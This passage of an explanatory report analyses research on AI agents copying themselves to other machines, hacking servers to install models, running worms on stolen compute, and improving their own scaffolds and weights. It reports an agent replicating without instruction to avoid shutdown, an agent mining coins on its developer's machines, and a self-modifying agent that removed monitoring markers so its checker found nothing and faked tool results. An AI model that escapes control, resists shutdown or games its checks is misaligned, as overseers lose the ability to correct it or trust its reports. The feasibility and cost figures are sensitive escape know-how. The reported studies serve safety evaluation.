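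The team didn't say how much, if anything, the agent earned or who would have received the coins. There is no sign that the agent spent any on its own upkeep. Alibaba paid for the electricity, processors and training throughout, so the agent took compute but didn't fund itself. An ordinary firewall detected the traffic, but the researchers had to investigate further to trace it to the agent. An agent that mined on its developer's machines might eventually earn enough to pay for a server elsewhere, but it would then have to get a working copy of itself onto that server.

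## Copying itself to other computers

To move to another computer, an agent needs its weights, scaffold, memory and credentials there. The scaffold and memory are mostly code and text, which take seconds to send, and the credentials are a few passwords and keys. The weights are much larger. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, take up about 119 GB. Sending them takes about 16 minutes over a fast connection (one gigabit per second) and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

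An agent can easily send its files to another computer, but getting a working copy to run there is harder. The model's weights need a program to load them, and that program has to suit the new machine's processors, drivers and operating system. One missing piece of software, or slightly too little memory, can stop it from working. The agent then has to start the scaffold, connect it to the model and leave both running after it logs out. Commands that worked on one machine may fail on the next.

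Even a running copy may not be independent of the original. If its scaffold sends text to a model on the old machine, switching off that machine stops both. Copies that share accounts also depend on each other, as described earlier, and if they share a wallet, one can spend money the other was keeping for server rent.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, defines self-replication fairly strictly. An agent must create a running copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a machine it has access to, and the copy must keep working if the original stops. Copies of a hosted agent can't meet that last condition, so the team concentrated on open-weight models.

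The team put 32 models into the same scaffold and told each agent to replicate itself, without explaining how. The agent had to log in to the target computer, transfer the files, get the model running and start the scaffold. The team simulated the target computer with a container (a sealed-off environment on a physical server) that had only basic software installed. Each agent got ten tries, and the largest models had two hours per try.

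Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in copying themselves at least once. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten tries. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 40 percent for the smaller model and 40 to 89 percent for the larger. Every model that succeeded scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. None of the 32 was newer than January 2025, so a larger share of today's open-weight models would probably succeed.

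The team also tried harder versions of the task, and agents sometimes succeeded in each of them. In one, an agent working on something else found out that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being asked. In others, the target computer lacked software or disk space, or the agent had instructions to avoid shutdown. Agents also did things the team had not expected, such as stopping other programs that got in their way.

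Critics of the team's first study, from December 2024, found gaps in its statistics. They also objected that the replication involved little more than copying and running files, checking port numbers, writing simple scripts and looking for errors. That is fair, but setting up a copy on an ordinary machine doesn't require much more. The more serious limitation is that the agents already had access to the target machine. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the broader RepliBench benchmark, concluded in 2025 that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

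### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, removed that permission in its May 2026 study. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into a server, take full control of it, and install a model and scaffold there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

Palisade made the task easier in several ways. It built the targets itself, gave each one a single simple weakness, and left out the defences a company would normally have. The targets also held login details that real web applications rarely expose. The agents' instructions named the target, so they didn't have to search for one, and every target had the GPUs and disk space to run the model.

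Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, the best of the models from a year earlier. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33 percent. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to 73 percent for Opus 4.6, 27 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 15 percent for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Excluding refusals gives a better measure of ability, but someone who simply asked a model to do the task would get results closer to the lower rates.

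Palisade also recorded how far each run got. The table shows the runs in which Anthropic's models did not refuse.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Moved the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got the model to respond | 2 | 6 | 29 |

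All three models almost always broke into the target computers, so the improvement came from installing the copy afterwards. Opus 4.5 usually moved the weights, but in most of those runs it never got the copied model working. This suggests that installing a copy was the main difficulty on these targets, though better-defended ones would also have been harder to break into.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate therefore measures how well it installs a different, weaker model. When Qwen3.5-122B was itself the attacker, it succeeded in only 19 percent of the runs it did not refuse, so the installed model would be a much less capable attacker than the model that installed it. Qwen3.6-27B installed its own weights, so its 33 percent is better evidence of self-replication than Opus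 4.6's 81 percent.

Palisade then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first copy, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, again without refusals. The targets differed between steps, so the falling success rates do not necessarily mean the copies had become less capable. If the steps are independent and each gets one try, the chance of completing all three is about one in 900. But a working copy can try again, which would raise the odds.

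Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain. Palisade gave one instruction to an agent on a rented machine in Canada, and the agent copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to India. Each time, the agent broke into the target through a different weakness, installed its own weights and scaffold, and started the new copy. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened before Palisade ended the experiment.

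The chain is good evidence that an agent can copy itself for several generations, but a single completed run can't show how often it would work. Palisade also supplied the four machines, with suitable hardware, and arranged for each copy to find the next target at a known address. It suspects that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with enough GPU memory, which few servers on the internet have.

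Some agents avoided the large transfer by downloading the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Palisade had not suggested this, and saw it most often with Opus 4.6. An agent built on a popular open-weight model therefore only has to transfer its scaffold, memory and credentials, which may total a few megabytes.

### A worm that runs on stolen compute

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Conventional worms follow fixed instructions, so they can fail on a system their programmers did not anticipate. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype from 2026 that uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built it. When the worm takes over a computer with a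 GPU, it runs an open-weight model there and uses the model's output to attack other computers.

The researchers ran the worm on a network of Linux computers, Windows computers and smart devices, where it spread through weaknesses common in company networks. Some infected machines could provide the computing power to run the model, while others served only as footholds for reaching more machines. There would then be more infected machines than complete agents, and removing the few that ran the model could disable many of the rest.

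The worm's operator doesn't pay for inference or hosting, so each new infection costs them nothing. But the worm needs a steady supply of computers with good GPUs whose owners don't notice the extra load. The prototype is evidence that the method works technically, but weaker evidence about how long such a worm would last against defenders looking for it.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether an agent could also do without good GPUs. They reported on 12 October that small models might be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Their evidence comes from separate experiments on setting up a model, running one on very cheap hardware, and spreading from device to device.

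In the setup experiment, a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The machines included a small circuit board for hobbyists, a Mac and a computer with a gaming graphics card. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and reports that it was installing Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly smaller model from Meta. The agent could adapt to unfamiliar machines, but it installed a different model on them rather than a copy of itself.

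Agents succeeded on eight types of hardware, but *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first generation had only a 45 percent success rate at the setup task. When agents left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84 percent. Giving the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser did not help, according to 华尔街见闻, because the small model could not identify which questions to send. If an agent is built on public weights, its notes may be the most valuable thing it passes on.

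For the hardware experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, so they split the model across the boxes. Each box did its part of the calculation and passed the result to the next. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so the experiment tested whether the hardware could run it, not whether an agent could set it up.

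The experiment on spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. Smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

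Four successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes two other simplifications that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The devices required no login, so the researchers call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it, and it installed Llama 3.1 8B on them instead.

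### What 0.39 tokens per second allows

At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 TV boxes can produce about 33,700 tokens a day (0.39 × 86,400 seconds). The table applies that speed to three kinds of work from earlier sections.

| Work | Tokens the model writes | Time on the 15 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One short blog post | 1,500 | A little over an hour |
| A job of 100 steps, with 1,000 tokens written at each | 100,000 | Three days |
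| A simulated year of running a vending machine | 60 to 100 million | Five to eight years |

These times don't include the time spent reading. A model usually reads faster than it writes, but an agent may have far more to read. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, found that a much smaller model on a cheap single-board computer read nearly three times as fast as it wrote. If the TV boxes had the same ratio, reading the five million tokens of history in a 100-step job would take another 52 days. Storing earlier calculations would avoid most of that reading, but it uses memory, and each box has only 4 GB.

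The 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but few households own that many. A group spread across different homes would probably be slower and less reliable. If each transfer between homes added a twentieth of a second, the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second. Switched-off boxes would be a bigger problem. If each box were on 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be on together only 46 percent of the time. Spare boxes holding the same parts of the model would help, but the agent would have to take those over too.

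More boxes would not make one agent think much faster. According to 华尔街见闻, an existing botnet called Kimwolf controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million boxes would make about 133,000 groups of 15, with a combined output of 52,000 tokens per second. The article gives 80,000, which would require faster groups. That output would be useful for work that divides into many small jobs, but a long task in which each step depends on the last would still run at 0.39 tokens per second.

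A smaller model can be much faster. Saxton's had one billion weights and wrote about 13 tokens per second, or 1.1 million a day, on a board with 4 GB of memory. But it passed only six of eight simple checks. When Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and asked it to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, it tried anyway. A version with four billion weights would not fit in the board's free memory. A model on a cheap device is therefore either too slow for most work or makes too many mistakes.

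Slowness matters more if the agent is trying to earn money than if its only goal is to keep running. A customer won't wait three days for a small job, and the income would be tiny anyway. At $3.33 per million tokens, the cost calculated earlier for a much larger model on a shared server, a day's output from the 15 boxes is worth about 11 cents. An agent that only needs to keep running can be slow, because stolen electricity and hardware cost it nothing. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double its numbers.

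### Which objections hold

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion, writing that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His reasons, as quoted by Nolan, were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and access to the machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also objected that the tests were simplified and did not show self-replication.

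| Experiment | Did the agent have to break in? | What it installed | What the new copy still depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | No | Its own weights and scaffold | Nothing on the original machine |
| Palisade, Qwen models | Yes, on simple targets | Their own weights and scaffold | Nothing on the original machine |
| Palisade, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Yes, on simple targets | Qwen3.5-122B and a scaffold | Nothing on the original machine, but the copy was a different model |
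| Anthropic, spreading between eight devices | No | Llama 3.1 8B and a scaffold | GLM-5.2 on a separate server |

Kurtzer and Shwartz-Ziv are right that Anthropic's eight-device experiment did not show self-replication in the strict sense. GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model, and the spreading depended on a server the researchers could have switched off. None of the installations was a copy by the Fudan team's definition. Zhou and Freeman concede the main point in a sentence that Saxton quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But they write in their summary that GLM-5.2 and stronger models "are capable of end to end replication", which is more than the experiment supports.

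The objection about hacking is also correct for Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't apply to the wider claim. Palisade's agents and the adaptive worm did break into machines, though poorly defended ones. Removing the login from Anthropic's test devices made success more likely than it would be on a typical home network. The scenario still isn't absurd, because human criminals have already taken over millions of similar devices without a language model.

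Kurtzer's point about agency concerns whether an agent is inclined to spread. Instructing the worm to spread doesn't invalidate a test of whether it can, though it would be a serious flaw if Zhou and Freeman had presented the worm's behaviour as spontaneous. The Fudan scenario in which an agent copied itself without an instruction is more relevant to inclination.

A stronger reason for doubt is that Anthropic never combined its successes. A small model set up other models, people set up the TV boxes, and a large model on a server did the spreading. A replicator that lived on TV boxes would have to do all of this with a model running on the boxes, at about 0.39 tokens per second. Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if they do, such a model will still have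 to find vulnerable devices, divide itself between them and keep enough of them running.

Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, according to critics of Palisade quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This is a good objection for monitored networks, but it is weaker for home networks, where few people watch the traffic, and for AI companies, whose staff move large models all the time. A small model also attracts less attention. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up only 4 GB, about as much as a long film.

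One of those experts, Watkins, also considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs too much hardware. That still seems right for an agent relying on machines it finds. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion weights. At 8 bits each, five trillion weights would take up 5,000 GB and fill at least five of the eight-GPU servers described earlier. Sending the file over a one-gigabit connection would take about 11 hours, so the transfer is possible. But the agent would then need to keep at least five connected servers running, either by renting them for roughly $150 an hour in total or by hijacking them without the owner noticing.

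## Improving its own instructions, tools and memory

An agent that copies itself also copies its bad habits, and its methods may stop working when conditions change. The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to change the agent's scaffold, not the model's weights. The agent can rewrite its instructions, build a better tool or keep notes on what has worked. These are edits to text and code, so they need no extra hardware. Notes on what had worked helped later copies in Anthropic's setup experiment.

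A stronger version of the idea is that such improvements build on one another, because a better agent is also better at improving itself. Researchers test this with a loop:

1. A model reads the records of earlier attempts and proposes a change to the scaffold.
2. The agent makes the change, which produces a new version of itself.
3. The new version attempts a set of tasks, and a program scores the results.
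4. If the score has risen, the new version replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a stricter scheme, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so current systems rely on tests instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which started with a very simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands and edit files, but its editing tool could only overwrite a whole file. The team measured progress on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, and in a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

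The system keeps an archive of versions instead of a single current one. Each round, it picks a parent from the archive at random, with chances proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the version's score and n is the number of working children it already has. A version that scores 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An untried version that scores 20 percent gets 0.05, so the system still explores it fairly often. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes up one general improvement, and the parent then edits its own code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did score worse than their parents.

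After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot set. The improvements were ordinary engineering changes that let the agent view part of a file, replace one piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The team also ran the system with parts removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks.

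| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Parent is always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive; parent is always the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most relevant to whether improvements build on one another. In that control, the starting agent made all the changes and never got better at making them, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full run. The 11-point difference is evidence that improved agents make better improvements. The size of that effect is uncertain, because the full run cost more than twice as much as this control and the team gives only one score for each control.

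Self-modification also often went wrong. Only 51 percent of the agents that the full system produced could still do basic code editing. With an archive, a broken version wastes only time and money. An agent with no owner would need a backup of its old version and a separate program to restore it, because the broken version might be unable to do so.

The system also cheated on one of its tests. On very long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool's results, such as a report that all tests had passed, without using the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop again to find a scaffold that prevented this. Their scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool, and a checking program treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign of faked tool use. One version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite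 an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing. The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

The team had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. An agent with no owner would normally be able to see and edit all its own tests.

### Successors, and whether the gains carry over

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes several successors. One, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, favours parent agents whose descendants perform well, even if the parents themselves score lower.

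In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the loop chooses improvements. Earlier systems proposed each change after looking at one failed attempt. Theirs can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which helps distinguish a lasting weakness from a chance failure. Using Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the system raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 51 to 93 percent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 78 percent with the same number of tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it improved from 68 to 78 percent, solving only three more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

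These results matter for an agent on a tight budget. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-35B takes up about 17.5 GB, so it could fit on the gaming card described earlier. The Polyglot run took 40 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $1,200 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for such a server. That is far less than $22,000 but enough to pay for more than three months of the small-model agent's upkeep. An agent could avoid this cost by starting with a scaffold that someone else has improved, since several of these teams publish their code.

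An improved scaffold is more useful if it also works with other models and on other tasks. The table shows scores before and after the team replaced the starting scaffold with the improved one, with no further changes.

| System | Scaffold improved on | Then tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
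| Darwin | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20% | 24.5% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel | SWE-bench, with Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45% | 75% |
| Mendel | Polyglot, with Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Pro, a harder version | 16.7% | 26.7% |
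| Huxley | Polyglot, with Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Most of the gains carried over at least partly, so the scaffolds had not simply memorised their practice tasks. But the difference in the fourth row is only about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance, and in the last row the improved scaffold did worse than the original. The table is also limited to tests that involve coding.

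In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two other kinds of work: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Its median score was 0 on both until the researchers manually rewrote its procedure for proposing improvements. They then built a system that can edit its own procedure for proposing improvements. It scored 0.71 on the papers and 0.37 on the robot task, about as well as the manually adapted version or slightly better.

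The team next gave the system a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. An improvement procedure developed on the first two jobs raised the median score from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure made no progress. This is good evidence that an agent can get better at improving itself and that the gain can carry over to new work.

The advantage nearly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which agents could keep editing their procedures, those with earlier practice reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice helped the agents early on, but there is little sign that it raised their final level. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

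### Where the gains level off

Some of the largest gains came from repairing poor starting scaffolds. The starting agent in *Hyperagents* scored 0 at judging papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Fixing a fault like that can improve an agent's score a lot, but the agent can only get that gain once.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and scaffolds that already worked well. They applied four improvement methods to two scaffolds on two benchmarks, one of banking tasks and one of command-line work. They then ran each of the 16 resulting agents eight times on every task. The average success rate rose for 11 agents and fell for five, with changes from -2.2 to +6.6 points. Eight of the 11 agents that improved also cost more per attempt.

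Each of the 16 agents also solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed all eight times, but failed every time on others that the starting agent had sometimes solved. An agent with no owner could therefore improve on average and still lose a skill it needs, such as renewing its server.

The underlying model limits how much a better scaffold can improve an agent. With its starting scaffold, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent scored between 19 and 23 percent on SWE-bench with each of three models. With the same improved scaffold, it scored 33 percent using o3-mini, 50 percent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5 percent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The better scaffold let each model use more of the ability it already had, so differences in ability had a larger effect on the scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that a system like theirs can't exceed the limits of its model, and suggest letting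 it retrain the model too.

A better scaffold can still make new tasks achievable. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports gains on tasks the agent had not seen during the loop, including more tasks solved at least once in three tries. But none of the methods it compared improved steadily, and one produced its best version on the first attempt in both areas tested. *When Rules Learn* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that writes its own rules for finding legal cases. The later rules were no better overall than the early ones, and every phase produced both good and bad rules. Progress in such a system depends heavily on having a reliable test to identify the bad rules so they can be discarded.

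### What makes a good test

The loop works best when a test is quick, cheap and hard to cheat on, and coding benchmarks come close to meeting all three conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues could test an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks for about $5, with a program checking the answers. Testing on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

Even these scores are noisy. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that an agent's results differ between runs on the same tasks, even when the model always chooses its most probable token. Choosing the version with the highest score therefore favours lucky ones. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each attempts 60 tasks. The best score will be about 60 percent on average, so the loop will seem to have found an improvement even though no version is better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

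*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) cites an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, most of which fell into at least two evaluation traps. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same methods seem to work on one benchmark and fail on another, and that their rankings change from paper to paper. Noise may explain some of this disagreement.

One safeguard is to choose between versions of an agent by testing them on tasks that weren't used to create them. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent without this check scored 100 percent on its practice tasks and 33 points lower on the final test. But extra checks cost money, and Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the costs of verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can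 go.

### Learning from customers and bans

An agent trying to support itself needs to make money and avoid losing its accounts. Qu and colleagues propose a loop in which the agent monitors its profits, failures and bans, tests a change, puts it to use, and returns to the old version if results get worse. This restores the code, but not a closed account, a lost customer or money already spent.

Market feedback is also slow. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a new way of bidding for jobs, which succeeds 55 percent of the time, is better than its old one, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials needed for each strategy is then about

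n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.50 and 0.55, n is about 1,560. The table assumes that each trial takes a day, that the agent does one at a time, and that it spends $11.60 a day, the small-model budget from earlier.

| Old and new success rates | Trials of each strategy | Total time | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 8.6 years | $36,000 |
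| 50% and 60% | 385 | 2.1 years | $8,900 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 6 months | $2,100 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 10 weeks | $840 |

At about 8 cents per Polyglot task, the 3,120 trials in the first row would cost around $260, and they could all run at once. Two versions of an agent can also attempt the same benchmark tasks, which removes some of the noise, but they can't bid for the same job under identical conditions. Over 8.6 years, the market would also change so much that the result would be useless.

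A hundred copies could share the work and finish in a month, for about the same total running cost. But they would need a hundred times as many customers, and possibly more accounts.

But an agent doesn't have to meet scientific standards. If it tried each strategy 30 times and kept whichever did better, it would choose the 55 percent strategy about 65 percent of the time. This test would take two months instead of 8.6 years. An agent that survived long enough could improve gradually despite many wrong choices. It could also find large improvements fairly quickly, as the last row shows.

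Bans are harder to learn from because they are rare and each one loses the agent an account. Suppose the agent loses 5 percent of its accounts each month and wants to confirm that a change in behaviour halves that rate. By the same formula, it needs about 900 account-months with each behaviour and would lose about 68 accounts in total. The companies may not explain the bans, so the agent might also blame the wrong cause.

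Agents get feedback much more quickly on technical work, such as keeping a server running, than on finding customers or staying in good standing with a bank. Self-improvement is therefore likely to help more with the technical work.

### When memory and tools make an agent worse

An agent can change itself without a formal loop. Many agents record what worked and consult that record later, without testing it first. Shanghai AI Laboratory examined the consequences in its February 2026 risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

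The researchers tested agents built on 11 models in 40 cases from four areas of work. In each case, the agent was given a set of past actions, with the feedback each had received, and then a new request. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged across the 11 models.

| Area | Without stored experiences | With stored experiences |
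|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

The agents copied shortcuts that had been well received before, such as offering refunds they had no authority to give. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in either condition. A safety reminder in the instructions cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100 percent to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100 percent.

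The researchers designed these cases, so the results show how agents use a misleading record but not how often they would create one themselves. An agent working alone could do so, because its main feedback is whether customers pay. If a shortcut pleased a customer but led to a ban a month later, the agent might already have stored it as a success.

Tools caused similar problems. In one test, agents built a tool for one task, stored it, and then faced a similar but more sensitive task. Depending on the model, they reused the tool with an unsafe result in 24 to 56 percent of cases. In another test, agents looked for ready-made code online and found projects in which the researchers had planted malicious code. They used it in 82 to 95 percent of cases. A safety reminder reduced this to about 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the rate stayed above 60 percent for seven of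 the ten models tested with the reminder. An agent that keeps its own wallet key could lose all its money through one malicious download.

In a more reassuring experiment from the same report, researchers let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents built on four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using web pages with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 24 times out of 120, compared with 35 with the original file.

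The likely reason is that the agents had been reading posts about safety. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness, and the agents wrote some of that caution into their own instructions. A forum that rewarded recklessness might have had the opposite effect. Agents whose original instructions put security first were much less likely to rewrite them.

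## Improving or replacing its own model

A better scaffold lets an agent use more of its model's ability, but large gains usually require a better model. An agent built on open weights can train those weights further, on other people's data or on problems it sets itself. It can also download a newer model.

### Training open weights further

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by training on trillions of tokens, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

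Pretraining is far too expensive for an agent on a small budget. By a common rule of thumb, it takes about

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

arithmetic operations. For 30 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10^24. If each GPU does 400 trillion operations per second, the eight-GPU server in the earlier budget would take 27 years and cost about $7 million. A design that uses only a tenth of its weights for each token would cut both figures to a tenth.

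Post-training is much cheaper. It needs example data, compute, and a test of whether the new version is better than the old one. Training a model takes more memory than running it because the computer must also track how each weight should change. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights needs 64 GB and one with 30 billion needs 480 GB. An agent with less memory can freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which may be possible on one gaming graphics card.

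*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent gets internet access, a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and one of seven benchmarks on which to improve it. It has ten hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and must find its own data and write the code. The rules forbid training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and a language model checks each run for violations. The table gives weighted averages over four base models and all seven benchmarks.

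| Models tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% |
| Base models, untrained but shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Trained by GPT-5.5 | 27.8% |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 | 29.5% |
| Trained by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The scores for GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They used a later version of the benchmark, a scaffold designed for training models, and data they had already downloaded, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the other rows. They didn't test the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may do better.

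Agents are improving quickly at this work, but some of the gain is easy to get. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raises their score to 18.1 percent without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but expected getting beyond 50 percent to be much harder.

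An agent with no owner would already be running the developers' post-trained version rather than a base model, so it would need to train a model that scores above that version's 51.1 percent to improve. On average, switching to a model it had trained from the base would make the agent worse.

Agents sometimes beat a model's developers at training it for a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a benchmark for calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. The agent only had to improve the model on that benchmark, while Google was training it for general use. This kind of training might suit an agent that sells one service.

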